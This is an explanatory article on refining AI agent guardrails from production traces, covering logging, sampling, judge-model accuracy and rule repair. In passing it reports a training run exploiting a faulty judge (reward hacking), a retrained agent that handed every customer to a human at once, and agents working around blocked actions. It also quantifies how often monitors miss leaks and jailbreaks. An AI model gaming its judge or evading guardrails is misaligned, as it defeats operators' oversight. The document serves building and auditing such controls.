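# Improving AI agent guardrails from production traces, with human review before release

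## Guardrails, production traces and the steps of the loop

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks by calling tools, such as looking up an order, issuing a refund or editing a file. Most agents consist of a large language model with ordinary software around it. The model reads a request and the operator's instructions, then answers with text that names a tool and the values to pass to it. OpenAI's *Building Governed AI Agents* (2026), a guide for companies that want to deploy such systems, stresses that the operator's own code, not the model, executes each call.

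A guardrail can therefore act between the proposal of an action and its execution. It is a check outside the agent's own reasoning that allows a request, action or reply, blocks it, or escalates it to a person. Its policy is the set of rules it enforces, which people may have written or a model may have learned from labelled examples. Either way, the guardrail will sometimes be wrong, stopping a legitimate request or action (a false block) or letting a violation through (a false allow).

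Organisations that run agents usually store a record of each run, called a trace, which can reveal both kinds of guardrail error. Each corrected version of the guardrail produces new traces, so the process is a loop. This is risky because traces contain whatever customers and attackers wrote, and a bad correction makes the guardrail worse for everyone at once. Most organisations that have published such loops therefore involve a person at some point between collecting the traces and releasing the new version.

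### Where a guardrail acts

In a hypothetical online shop, an agent handles refund requests. When a customer writes in, the agent looks up the order, proposes a refund and replies. The shop can check the customer's message before the agent starts work, for instance to catch an attempt to make the agent ignore its instructions. It can check the proposed refund before issuing it. It can also check the reply before the customer reads it, in case it contains another person's card number or promises compensation that the shop does not offer.

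A check in one place does not cover the others. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, request checks in its toolkit run only for the first agent in a chain, and reply checks run only for the agent that writes the final answer. If the shop's front-desk agent passes the customer to a refund specialist, and the specialist calls the payment tool, neither check would cover the payment. OpenAI advises putting validation next to the tool that causes the side effect, and says the toolkit's tool checks run before and after every call to the tool they belong to.

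A request check can finish before the agent starts or run alongside it. Running both at once saves waiting time, but the agent may already have done work or caused a side effect by the time the check flags the request.

*GuardianAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of agent failures, includes a guardrail design for tool calls that uses all three possible decisions. The guardrail intercepts each call before execution. If the call breaks a rule, for example because a user ID is missing, the guardrail returns the reason, and the agent revises its plan and tries again, up to a set limit. If every attempt fails, the guardrail blocks the call permanently and alerts a person, who receives the full interaction history and the feedback from each attempt.

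The check may be a line of code that compares two dates, a small trained classifier, or a language model with a written description of what the agent is for. Model-based checks often produce a confidence score, and the operator sets the threshold above which the guardrail blocks. The sample policy in OpenAI's guide sets that threshold at 0.7 for jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to break its rules.

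### What one trace contains

Here is a trace from the refund shop, cut down to its essentials.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Time | 8 April, 10:42 |
| Request | Customer writes that a kettle leaks and asks for the money back |
| First tool call | Order lookup: kettle, $45, ordered 3 March, delivered 12 March |
| Second tool call | Proposed refund of $45 to the original card |
| Guardrail decision | Block, under rule R4: no refund more than 30 days after purchase |
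| Guardrail version | 12 |
| Reply | Agent tells the customer that the refund period has ended |
| Outcome | No refund; the customer complains the next day |

The shop's published terms give customers 30 days from delivery. This request came 36 days after the order but only 27 days after the kettle arrived, so the block was false. Rule R4 caused it by counting from the wrong date. The trace records the guardrail's decision but doesn't mark it as an error, so somebody has to check the shop's terms to learn what the decision should have been. When the correct label is in dispute, a person settles it, a step known as adjudication.

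Without the version number, an analyst who reads the April trace after the shop edits R4 in May cannot tell which wording led to the block. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) reports that Uber's logs include the policy version for every interaction.

### Why a fixed guardrail goes out of date

Rule R4 may once have been correct. Perhaps the shop used to count from the date of purchase, changed its terms, and nobody told the people who maintain the guardrail. Such changes are routine in customer service. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that handles refunds, late deliveries and missing items in seven regions for a food-delivery platform run by the Chinese company Meituan. Business owners revise the agent's procedures on their own schedule, sometimes while a version is serving customers. Tool formats also change, and engineers patch prompts.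 Any of these changes can make previously correct behavior wrong.

User requests also change. If the shop starts selling gift cards, customers will ask for refunds to a gift card, and a guardrail whose rules mention only the original payment method will block those requests.

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports how well the guard model of Sangfor, a Chinese technology company, handled new kinds of attack. A guard model is a separate classifier that screens a larger model's inputs and outputs. Between April and June 2026, Sangfor had to add fifteen new threat scenarios to its guardrail. Its staff, working by hand, had previously managed three or four a month at most. On the new scenarios, the version Sangfor had put into production at the end of March missed harmful requests and flagged harmless ones. It caught only 42.6% of harmful requests for help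 with gambling. Among prompts that wrap a request in role play, it caught 97.4% of the harmful ones but also flagged 66.9% of the harmless ones.

Sangfor picked these threats because they were slipping past the guardrail, so the figures reveal little about how it handles ordinary traffic. On six public safety benchmarks, the same version scored between 77 and 94 out of 100 on F1, which reflects both missed violations and false blocks. A guardrail can therefore do well on general tests and still fail badly on new threats.

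Local norms are a slightly different problem, since a general-purpose guardrail may not fit them even when it is first deployed. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a guardrail that keeps a memory of corrections, argues that what counts as acceptable depends on an organisation's own rules and its users' expectations. For example, one shop refunds spoiled food on the customer's word, while another requires a photograph. A guardrail supplier can't know in advance which rule a shop follows, and the shop may later change it.

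### What the loop can change

*A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) groups the parts that these agents change into the model, its context (instructions and memory), its tools, and the architecture that connects them. For guardrails, grouping them by what a reviewer can read is more practical, and it gives four candidates for change: written rules, a memory of past corrections, the weights of a guard model, and the agent itself.

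Written rules are the easiest to review. A store manager who has never programmed can judge a change such as replacing "purchase" with "delivery" in R4. OpenAI recommends keeping the policy as a versioned file, so that its history shows every edit. Rules become harder to read as their number grows. *Trace2Policy* (2026), a system for auditing shipping records, compiled its rules into 1,193 lines of Python in about nine layers. A programmer can read each line, but it is harder to predict how the layers will treat a given shipment.

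A reviewer can also understand a change without being able to tell whether any evidence supports it. OpenAI's guide demonstrates an automatic tuner that lowers a guardrail's threshold, starting from a deliberately high 0.95, whenever the guardrail misses too many violations. On sixteen test cases, the tuner lowered the jailbreak threshold to 0.90, and the guardrail went from catching six of eight jailbreaks to catching all eight. The tuner also lowered the threshold for off-topic requests five times, to 0.70, but every score for that check stayed at zero, probably because the test cases were labeled only for jailbreaks and so included no off-topic case to catch. The program saved both thresholds in the tuned configuration. Both look reasonable, so a reviewer who read only that file would not know that the off-topic threshold had no evidence behind it.

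A memory of past corrections gives the guardrail notes on earlier mistakes without changing the guardrail itself. In the refund shop, a note might read, "A leaking appliance qualifies for a refund without a return." Each note is in plain language, so a reviewer can agree or disagree with it, but it is harder to judge which cases the note will affect. A similarity search typically selects the notes for each new case, and a note about kettles may turn up when a customer asks about a washing machine.

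Reviewers cannot read a guard model's weights directly. Sangfor's model has 1.7 billion parameters, and a reviewer would learn nothing from comparing the old values with the new ones. Reviewers have to rely on the training examples and the test results instead. Each of Sangfor's updates starts from about 4,000 synthetic examples, and staff spend roughly two hours on a round, mostly confirming the threat and preparing the evidence, which leaves little time for reading examples.

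Changing the agent is a different kind of intervention, because it alters what reaches the guardrail in the first place. If the refund agent stops proposing doubtful refunds, the number of blocks falls although nobody has touched the guardrail. New instructions for the agent are text, as readable as a rule, though their effect on a language model is less certain than the effect of a rule in code. New weights are as opaque as those of a guard model, and Meituan's experience shows how little the training data reveal about the result. Jiang and colleagues started from one version of their model and trained it in three ways on the same few hundred repaired mistakes, with the same training budget:

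- Imitating the repairs directly destabilised the model until it emitted tool calls without stopping.
- Training it to prefer each repair over the original mistake produced a model that handed customers to a human in the first turn. It passed 15.1% of simulated cases.
- In the method that Meituan deployed, the model served as its own teacher, and only the teacher's copy had access to the diagnosis and the repair. This version passed 94.1%.

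A reviewer who had read every repair and approved them all would have approved all three models.

### From trace to release

Applied to the faulty rule R4, one turn of the loop goes as follows.

1. Collect. The shop stores its traces and draws a sample, adding cases that customers complained about. People set the sampling rules and software applies them.
2. Label. A judge model, a second and usually stronger model, marks each sampled decision as right or wrong. A person decides the disputed cases.
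3. Draft. The proposer, who may be an employee or may be a program, groups the errors, traces a cluster of them to R4 and drafts new wording. A draft touches no customer, so it needs no approval yet.
4. Test. An engineer freezes the new version as a candidate and runs it on a held-out set, labelled cases to which the proposer has had no access. People decide the pass marks, and they should do so before anyone has the results.
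5. Approve. The candidate comes to an approval gate, a point it cannot pass until an authorised person agrees.
6. Release. In shadow mode the shop runs the candidate on live traffic and records its decisions without enforcing them. A staged rollout then enforces the candidate on a small share of traffic before extending it to the rest. A person decides on each extension, or sets the limits within which software may do so.
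7. Watch. The shop compares errors and complaints with those under the old version. If they get worse, a rollback restores the previous guardrail. Software can trigger the rollback, but a person has to decide what to do about the cause.

Sangfor and Meituan put their main human decisions at different points in the loop. Ming and colleagues write that people at Sangfor confirm that a threat is real before a round begins, and take over any scenario that the system has twice failed to solve. That happened in one of the fifteen scenarios, an attack in a language with little training data. In between, software generates the examples, trains the model and applies numerical thresholds for deployment, although the paper also mentions a release review. Sangfor keeps the human confirmation at the start because it makes the loop harder to poison with false evidence. At Meituan, the main human decision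 comes at the end, when a person approves each release. Inspection, diagnosis and training run automatically before that, and an outside AI model does the diagnosis.

In the scheme that Jiang and colleagues adopt, a system is human-in-the-loop if people review each update, human-on-the-loop if it improves automatically while people oversee it and control deployment, and closed-loop if it runs without human intervention. They classify CARE as human-on-the-loop. The first two categories are closer than their names suggest, since a person who approves every release does in a sense review every update. The difference is whether that person examines each correction or only the finished version.

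### Approving a change is not approving an action

The same phrase also commonly refers to approving a single tool call, as in OpenAI's documentation on human-in-the-loop approval. When the agent proposes to cancel an order, for example, the run pauses and records a request for approval instead of executing the call. A person approves or rejects the call, and the run resumes from its saved state, possibly much later. The decision doesn't change the guardrail, so the next cancellation will pause in the same way.

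Approving a candidate guardrail determines how the shop will treat every action from then on. Wrongly rejecting one refund costs one customer $45, but approving a guardrail that blocks one more in every hundred legitimate refunds stops nearly two thousand of them a week at the volume of the shop described below. Judging a guardrail also takes different evidence from judging a single action. The order, the dates and the terms are enough to judge the kettle refund, but to judge a new version of R4 the reviewer needs error rates over many cases and a list of the cases whose outcome would change.

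Decisions on single actions can still provide data for the loop. In *Trace2Policy*, human auditors review every case as part of their normal work, and their verdicts also serve as labels, with no separate labelling needed. The plan is to let high-confidence cases gradually skip this review. This would save labour, but the auditors would no longer produce labels for those cases.

### The refund agent in numbers

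The shop's agent proposes 200,000 actions a week, of which 2,000 break the shop's policy and 198,000 are legitimate. For these figures, the guardrail either allows or blocks each action.

| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 1,900 | 100 | 2,000 |
| Legitimate actions | 1,980 | 196,020 | 198,000 |
| Total | 3,880 | 196,120 | 200,000 |

The false-allow rate is the share of violations that the guardrail lets through, 100 / 2,000, or 5%. The false-block rate is the share of legitimate actions that it stops, 1,980 / 198,000, or 1%. Both are a little worse than the rates Pal and colleagues give for Uber's production guardrail, which are below 2% and below 1%.

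The shop's guardrail blocks only 1% of legitimate actions, but 1,980 of its 3,880 weekly blocks (51%) are wrong. Legitimate actions outnumber violations by 99 to 1, so 1% of legitimate actions (1,980) is slightly more than 95% of violations (1,900). If a tenth of all actions were violations and both error rates stayed the same, the guardrail would block 19,000 violations and 1,800 legitimate actions, and under 9% of its blocks would be wrong. A customer-service manager therefore cannot tell from an error rate alone how many of the blocks they review are mistakes.

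Of the 196,120 allowed actions, 100 (about 0.05%) are violations, so someone who read allowed actions at random would go through about 1,961, on average, for each violation found.

OpenAI's guide uses the standard terms precision, the share of blocks that are right, and recall, the share of violations that the guardrail catches. Here precision is 49% and recall is 95%. Accuracy is a poor guide for this shop because the guardrail gets 197,920 of 200,000 decisions right, or 98.96%, while one that allowed everything would get 198,000 right, or 99%. Which guardrail the shop should prefer depends on what a wrongly paid refund costs compared with a wrongly refused one, and someone at the shop has to set that figure because there is no formula for it.

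The shop's logs contain only the bottom row of the table (3,880 blocks and 196,120 allowed actions), and every other number depends on labels.

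## Collecting traces and measuring the guardrail's errors

People can label a guardrail's decision only if the trace contains enough information to reconstruct it. Pal and colleagues report that Uber logs the policy version, the guardrail's decision, the agent involved, the boundary checked (the user's request or the agent's reply), how long the check took and the final outcome. Uber keeps separate rules for requests and replies, so an analyst needs to know which boundary was checked to correct the right set.

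A log should also distinguish the guardrail's decisions from technical failures. About 2.1% of Uber's production prompts are longer than the guardrail accepts, and the serving system rejects them before they reach the model. At the refund shop, 2.1% of a week's actions would be 4,200, more than its 3,880 blocks. If the shop logged such rejections as ordinary blocks, its analysts would spend much of their time looking for faulty rules in cases where the guardrail had not applied any.

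The guardrail's input may differ from the trace. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a guardrail that allows or blocks a coding agent's actions. It reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's commentary, which might lead it to a bad decision, or the results of tool calls, where hostile text usually enters. If the agent tries to cancel job "abc123", a labeller with the full trace can tell whether the agent found that job in a query or made it up, but the guardrail can't. The log should therefore keep the guardrail's input as well as the whole run, so that the labeller can tell whether an error came from poor judgement or missing information.

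Sometimes neither contains the fact that decides whether an action was allowed. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) describes actions that look proper to the agent but break the organisation's policy because of facts the agent can't see. For example, the kettle customer might already have received store credit by telephone, which would appear in the shop's accounts but not in the conversation. Accounts change, so the shop has to copy the relevant records into the trace at the time of the decision.

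### Limits on keeping and reusing customers' data

A complete trace also contains information about a customer. Uber's routine metrics include identifiers and aggregate figures but no text from requests or replies. When engineers need the text to investigate an error, they keep only a sample, redact or trim it, restrict who can open it, and delete it after a limited period.

Each of these measures can destroy evidence. Labellers don't need card numbers to apply R4, so those can be removed, but if a redaction tool also removed dates, nobody could tell that the kettle block was false. Replacing the dates with intervals ("27 days after delivery") keeps the information needed to apply the rule. Short retention periods cause a similar problem, because a customer who has had a refund may also dispute the original card payment, often up to four months later. A shop that deletes traces after 30 days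 will no longer have the one it needs.

The shop might not be allowed to reuse the text, even if it redacts the text and later deletes it. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for every use of personal data, such as consent, a contract with the customer, or a legitimate interest that the customer's interests do not outweigh. If the shop collected a message to handle a refund, training a guardrail on it is a new purpose. The shop must ask for consent or be able to show that the new purpose is compatible with the old one. If the shop replaces names with codes, the regulation still applies as long as somebody can reverse the codes. The regulation sets no fixed retention period, but a company may keep personal data only as long as its purpose requires.

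User consent is the cleanest basis for collecting traces, but it narrows the sample. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an analysis of real coding sessions only from accounts whose owners had opted in to such use. Companies with sensitive code may be less willing to opt in, and if so, an error rate measured on the opted-in accounts may not hold for them.

### Why block rates and disagreement rates are not error rates

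The shop can calculate the guardrail's block rate without labelling any actions. The guardrail blocked 3,880 of 200,000 actions, or 1.94%. A guardrail that let through all 2,000 violations and blocked 3,880 legitimate actions would have the same block rate. Pal and colleagues therefore use block rates, and disagreements between two versions of a guardrail, only for finding cases worth investigating.

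Measuring a guardrail's error rate requires labels that don't depend on the guardrail's decisions. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) lists in advance the objects that the agent may modify for each task. Any action that touches something else is out of scope, whatever the guardrail decided. The study can then count false allows and false blocks.

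The share of sessions that include a block doesn't show whether the blocks were correct. Anthropic reports that about 10% of coding sessions at the payroll company Gusto include a block, and calls this evidence that the guardrail is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks. The figure supports neither claim, because false blocks alone could produce it even if no action was dangerous. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), which builds tests of agents' compliance with policies, shows that if each of n calls has an independent chance p of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in the whole run is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Anthropic had earlier measured a false-block rate of 0.4% per call among its own employees. At that rate, a session of 26 harmless calls has a 10% chance of at least one false block. False blocks probably cluster in practice, so the formula is only a rough guide.

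The rate at which two guardrail versions disagree doesn't show how often either one is wrong. When one version blocks an action and the other allows it, one of them must be wrong, but the log doesn't show which. If they disagree on 1% of actions, one version may be wrong on all of those actions, or each may be wrong on half. They may also both be wrong on any number of the actions where they agree.

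### What a blocked action would have done

After the guardrail allows a refund, evidence about that decision can keep arriving for months. The customer may send back an empty box, or the bank may report a stolen card. A blocked refund produces no such evidence, so the trace never shows what would have happened if the guardrail had allowed it. Lenders have the same problem because they never learn whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

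How much this matters depends on the rule. R4 is about dates, so the shop's terms and the delivery record settle the kettle case without later evidence. A rule against refunds to suspected fraudsters is harder to check, because the best evidence of fraud would have come from paying the refund.

The rest of the trace can also be misleading. When Claude Code's guardrail blocks an action, it returns the reason to the agent, which usually finds another way to do the task. The outcome at the end of the trace is then the result of the second attempt, not the blocked action.

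If an agent never takes an action, the checks that follow it also go untested. In *PROBE*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) trained a model to pose as a customer and provoke a flight-booking agent into breaking any of twenty policies, one of which limited the number of passengers. In one conversation the simulated customer kept asking for eight seats, but the agent never called the booking tool. With no booking to check, the researchers could not tell whether the agent would have respected the limit.

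Simulation can show part of what a blocked action would have done. Wu and Gong's guardrail applies each proposed action to a model of the organisation's records and checks whether the result would break a rule. This would reveal a second payment for the same kettle, but not what the customer would do next. The shop could also let a small random share of blocked actions through and observe what happens. One percent of its weekly blocks is about 39 actions, of which about 19 would be real violations. The shop might accept that for small refunds, but would be unlikely to accept it for actions that disclose another customer's address.

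### Choosing which traces to read

People can read very few traces. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 agent transcripts a week, and people review about 50 of them, according to company reporting cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026). If staff chose those 50 at random from the flagged transcripts, they could estimate the share of correct flags to within about 14 percentage points, but they would learn nothing about the unflagged ones.

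Complaints are the easiest cases to collect, and customers often know facts that are missing from the trace. But customers rarely complain about errors in their favor, such as a refund they weren't owed. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest measures the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. That share correlates only weakly with confirmed user reports. Many people don't report what they see, some were looking for the forbidden content, and rare violations produce too few reports to track.

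When the shop is considering a particular change to the guardrail, it can run the new version in shadow mode and compare its decisions with the current version's. The cases where the two disagree are the ones the change would affect. But this comparison misses mistakes that both versions make. If they differ only in R4, for example, both would still wrongly block refunds to gift cards.

A judge model can read far more traces than people can and pass the suspicious ones to them. This helps people find more errors per hour, but the error rate among flagged traces may differ from the rate across all traffic. Anthropic compared coding sessions in which users approved actions by hand with sessions under its guardrail, using only sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the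 guardrail sessions. If the pipeline flags one kind of session more readily than the other, the gap across all sessions could be larger or smaller.

Hand-picked and synthetic cases have a similar limit. Anthropic's guardrail missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, but 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions. An employee had refused each of those 52 actions or someone had flagged it later, so the set excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed. With only 52 cases, sampling error alone means the true miss rate on such actions could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic measured false blocks on 10,000 real tool calls. Ordinary traffic works well for this because most of it is harmless.

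### Estimating false allows from a small sample

A random sample represents all traffic, but it contains few violations when violations are rare. The shop's 196,120 allowed actions include 100 false allows. A random sample of 1,000 allowed actions contains 0.51 false allows on average, and about 60% of such samples contain none. A sample with none gives an estimate of zero false allows in total, a sample with one gives 196, and a sample with two gives 392, so no sample of this size can give an estimate near 100.

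Suppose a judge model reads all the allowed actions and flags 1,000, which include 80 of the 100 false allows. The shop then has people read 500 flagged and 500 unflagged actions, drawn at random within each group. A typical result looks like this:

| Group | Actions | False allows (unknown to the shop) | Read | Found | Actions each read case stands for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 80 | 500 | 40 | 2 |
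| Unflagged | 195,120 | 20 | 500 | 0 | 390 |

The estimate multiplies the number found in each group by the number of actions that each read case stands for:

estimated false allows = (N₁ / n₁) × y₁ + (N₂ / n₂) × y₂

Here N is the size of a group, n is the number of cases read, and y is the number of false allows found. The estimated total is 2 × 40 + 390 × 0 = 80 false allows. Chance moves the flagged group's estimate by about 17 either way. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) uses the same two-part method to search police crash reports for mentions of pregnancy. It estimates the true cases among the reports its screen picked out, then uses a separate sample to estimate how many the screen missed, and adds the two.

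If a review of 500 unflagged actions finds no false allows, up to 0.6% of unflagged actions, or about 1,171 of 195,120, could still be false allows at 95% confidence. This limit comes from the rule of three. If a share p of unflagged actions were false allows, the chance of finding none in n readings would be about e^(−np). That chance falls to 5% when np is about 3, so the upper limit on the share is about 3/n.

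The shop's false-allow rate is therefore very uncertain. If the shop treats its 1,900 correct blocks as known, 80 false allows give a rate of 4%, but adding the upper limit of 1,171 for the unflagged group raises it to almost 40%. The true rate is 5%. To lower that limit to 100, people would have to read about 5,850 unflagged actions and find no false allows.

False blocks are much easier to estimate because they make up about half of all blocks. If people read a random 400 of the 3,880 blocks, they will find about 204 false ones. The estimated weekly total is then roughly 1,980 false blocks, give or take 180.

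Pinterest uses the same principle without dividing content into two groups. Each item's chance of selection rises with its number of views and with a risk score from an existing safety model, and a small constant keeps every item's chance above zero. The estimator divides each violation by its chance of selection, so favouring risky items does not inflate the estimate. At the same labelling budget, Dobi and colleagues found 6 to 11 times as many violations as when they sampled by views alone.

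Weighting the sample too heavily by the score can make the estimate less precise. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, weighting by the score made the confidence interval 46% narrower, but weighting by its fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as weighting by the score itself. Heavy weighting gives low-scoring items a tiny chance of selection, so the few violations found among them have a very large effect on the estimate. The shop has a mild form of this problem, since one false allow among its 500 unflagged readings would raise the estimate from 80 to 470.

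Researchers sometimes mistake the rate of errors among unflagged cases for the judge's miss rate. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) examines posts in which AI agents disclose information about their owners. People read 361 posts that the classifier had not flagged and found 6 disclosures. The paper reports 6/361, or 1.7%, as the false negative rate and concludes that missed disclosures are rare. But a false negative rate should divide missed disclosures by all real disclosures, not by unflagged posts. In the shop, only 0.01% of unflagged actions are false allows, yet the judge misses 20 of the 100 actions it should flag.

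Counting the judge's flags and having nobody read them would put the shop's false allows at 1,000, ten times too many. A standard correction exists:

true rate = (flagged rate − f) / (r − f)

Here f is the share of legitimate actions that the judge flags, and r is the share of violations that it flags. In the shop, f is 0.47% and r is 80%, and the formula correctly gives 100. If a validation test measured f as 0.50% instead, the formula would give 24. Dobi and colleagues also find that when violations are rare, a judge's false alarms distort the estimate far more than its misses do.

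### Labelling the sample

Uber uses a stronger judge model to label unlabeled production cases. The judge receives the interaction and a description of the agent's purpose, but not the guardrail's decision, which might bias its label. People then decide the correct label for cases where the judge and guardrail disagree, and for a sample of those where they agree. Without that sample, people would never see the mistakes that both models made. In the refund shop, if people read all 1,000 disagreements among the allowed actions but none of the agreements, they would find 80 false allows and report a rate of 4% instead of 5%.

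People who check a judge should see the same evidence as the judge, but not its verdict. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of agents that work with images, three experts independently labeled 100 runs without seeing the judge's verdicts. Each expert used the judge's instructions, completion criteria and record of database changes, so disagreements could not come from differences in information.

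*BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark of safety and refusals in long agent runs, sends a run to a human reviewer when the judge models differ materially, their confidence is low, or the evidence supports more than one reading. The reviewer gets the rule, the disputed exchange, the state of the system before and after it, and each judge's label and confidence. Seeing the labels saves time but may bias the reviewer towards them, so the shop should hide the labels when measuring the judge's accuracy.

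Labellers should judge the run itself, not the kind of case it came from. If an agent declines to do what a scenario tempts it to do, the run is not a violation. Wu and Gong first labelled each test scenario, then reviewed all 600 runs from five models and changed 32 labels (5.3%). With label errors on that scale, the shop could not reliably measure its 1% false-block rate.

Two people who label the same cases independently show whether the rules are clear enough to apply. The raw percentage of agreement can deceive, because two labellers who both answer "no violation" nearly every time will agree often by luck. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this. It is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect:

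κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Mishra and colleagues compared labels from the judge model they had used in training with human labels. Two of the researchers labelled 208 possible violations of four airline policies, such as the requirement to get the customer's confirmation before changing a booking. They disagreed on one, which gives a κ of 0.985, and the team compared the judge's labels with the remaining 207.

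| | People: violation | People: none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: violation | 38 | 121 | 159 |
| Judge: none | 4 | 44 | 48 |
| Total | 42 | 165 | 207 |

The judge and the people agreed on 38 + 44 = 82 cases, or 39.6%. The judge labeled 76.8% of cases "violation", and the people labeled 20.3% that way. By chance alone, they would agree on "violation" in 0.768 × 0.203 = 15.6% of cases and on "none" in 0.232 × 0.797 = 18.5%, for a total of 34.1%. So κ is (0.396 − 0.341) / (1 − 0.341), or about 0.08.

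This judge was consistently wrong, though it had looked reliable in an earlier test, where repeated calls on 50 conversations gave the same label more than 90% of the time. The training program then exploited its errors. During one training run, the judge went from reporting 133 missing confirmations to reporting 302, and a rule-based check verified none of them.

When violations are rare, a judge can agree with people most of the time and still be of little use. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) compared people's judgments with those of a committee of three recent models (Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3) on 30 runs from one benchmark. The committee agreed with people on 24 runs, or 80%, but κ was only 0.14. People found five violations, and the committee caught one of them. A judge that never reported a violation would have agreed with people on 25 of the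 30 runs.

The shop should keep its settled labels so it can reuse them as tests. OpenAI's *Build an Agent Improvement Loop with Traces, Evals, and Codex* (2026) demonstrates this on an invented company, turning comments from people and a model on the same five runs into tests that developers can rerun after each change.

### How well judge models match people

Most recent comparisons on agent traces concern whether the agent did its job well. In *iPrefBench* (2026), which tests whether phone agents respect a user's preferences, two people each labelled 50 runs against explicit criteria. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) had three people grade 117 runs on six aspects of how the agent planned and acted. In *iOSWorld* (2026), another test of phone agents, four people each graded 26 to 47 runs. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, had nine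 graduate students label 931 runs, with two to four students on each, and then tried six judging methods with five models. The table lists their results alongside those of the two comparisons on rule-breaking from the previous section.

| Source | Question for the judge | Cases | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| *iPrefBench* | Did the agent complete the task? | 100 runs | 97.0%, κ 0.94 |
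| *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* | How well did it plan and act? | Development part of 117 runs | κ 0.64 to 0.86, depending on the aspect |
| *iOSWorld* | Did it complete the task? | 26 to 47 runs per person | κ of at least 0.64 with each person |
| Wang and colleagues | Did it complete the task? | 931 runs | 76.4% to 90.9%, depending on method and model |
| *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* | Did it break a rule? | 30 runs | 80%, κ 0.14 |
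| Mishra and colleagues | Did it break a rule? | 207 labels | 39.6%, κ 0.08 |

Judges were much better at assessing task completion than at detecting rule-breaking, which is what a guardrail team needs. Two small comparisons can't establish a general pattern, and a shortage of violations can by itself lower κ. Even so, a judge's high score on task completion is weak evidence that it can be trusted with R4.

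Even the best figures would not carry over to the shop's traffic, because about half of the runs in Wang and colleagues' set were failures, while only about one in 2,000 of the shop's allowed actions is a violation. A judge that wrongly flagged 9% of legitimate actions, close to the error rate of the best judge in that study, would raise about 17,600 false alarms a week and catch at most 100 real violations.

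People also make mistakes. The students in Wang and colleagues' study agreed with each other 88.4% of the time before discussing their differences. If their mistakes were independent, each student was right about 94% of the time, slightly more often than the best judge.

More evidence helps a judge up to a point. When Wang and colleagues gave a simple judge 48 screenshots of a run instead of only the last one, its accuracy rose by 2.4 to 7.0 percentage points. More elaborate judging procedures did not consistently beat this simple one. A judge must see the steps to catch a fault that leaves the final reply unchanged, according to *trajectory-judge* (2026), which compared five judges on 400 runs. If the refund agent opened another customer's order before giving the right answer, a judge that read only the answer could not detect this.

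For some violations, plain code works better than a model judge. *Claw-Eval* (2026) gave a judge model the full transcript of each run, every tool call and the source code of the grading program. The judge still missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that a combination of fixed rules and model judgement had caught, and its reasoning sometimes excused the agent's behaviour. When it was also given the complete audit logs, it missed the same 12 and raised two more false alarms. The fixed rules compared the values in each tool call with what the policy allowed, and the shop could check R4's dates in the same way.

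Fixed rules can fail on real traffic too. *trajectory-judge* tested a rule about the required order of tools, which was written after the results showed which faults the original checker had missed. The rule caught all 50 planted faults of that kind, with no false alarms on clean runs. But it also flagged 27 of 47 runs by a real agent that the original checker had passed.

A team can test its judge without labelling more traffic by altering cases whose correct label it already knows. *CARGO* (2026), a method for evaluating agents in production, does this to distinguish a better judge from a more lenient one. A lenient judge flags fewer good answers but also fewer bad ones, so the test has to include both. The shop could start from the kettle trace, where the right decision is to allow the refund. Changing the kettle to a toaster should make no difference. Moving the request from 8 April to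 18 April puts it 37 days after delivery and changes the right decision to a block, so a judge that approves all three versions has not applied the rule.

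## Finding the cause and rewriting the rules

A label shows that the guardrail made a mistake, but not what to change. If the guardrail blocked a legitimate refund because a rule is too strict, the shop should loosen the rule. If the guardrail misapplied a sound rule, or the agent proposed the wrong amount, loosening the rule doesn't fix the fault and lets violations through.

### Sorting errors by cause

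An analyst at the refund shop can sort a labelled error by working down these questions and stopping at the first "no".

| Question | Cause if the answer is no | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the label right? | Wrong label | A labeller counted from the order date and marked a proper refund as a violation | Correct the label, and the labelling instructions if others made the same mistake |
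| Did the agent propose the right action? | Agent error | The customer paid $45, the agent proposed $450, and the guardrail blocked it | Fix the agent's instructions or tools |
| Does the policy still match what the shop sells and promises? | Changed product | The shop now sells gift cards, and the rules mention only the original payment method | Update every rule that the change affects |
| Does the written rule give the right answer when a person applies it literally? | Missing or wrong rule | R4 has the wrong starting date | Add or reword the rule |
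| Did the guardrail apply the rule correctly? | Misread rule | A customer writes "this isn't fraud, it just leaks", and the guardrail blocks the refund as fraud | Clarify the wording, supply a missing fact or replace the model's judgement with code |

Wrong labels and agent errors don't require changing the guardrail. In the $450 example, the customer deserved a refund, but the guardrail correctly blocked the one the agent tried to issue. If it had let the payment through, both the agent and the guardrail would need fixing.

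A product change and a wrong rule both lead to a rule edit, but a product change usually affects more than one rule. It also makes old labels unreliable. If the shop extends its refund period from 30 to 60 days, a case that people correctly labelled as a violation in April becomes a legitimate refund, so anyone who reuses the April labels has to recheck them.

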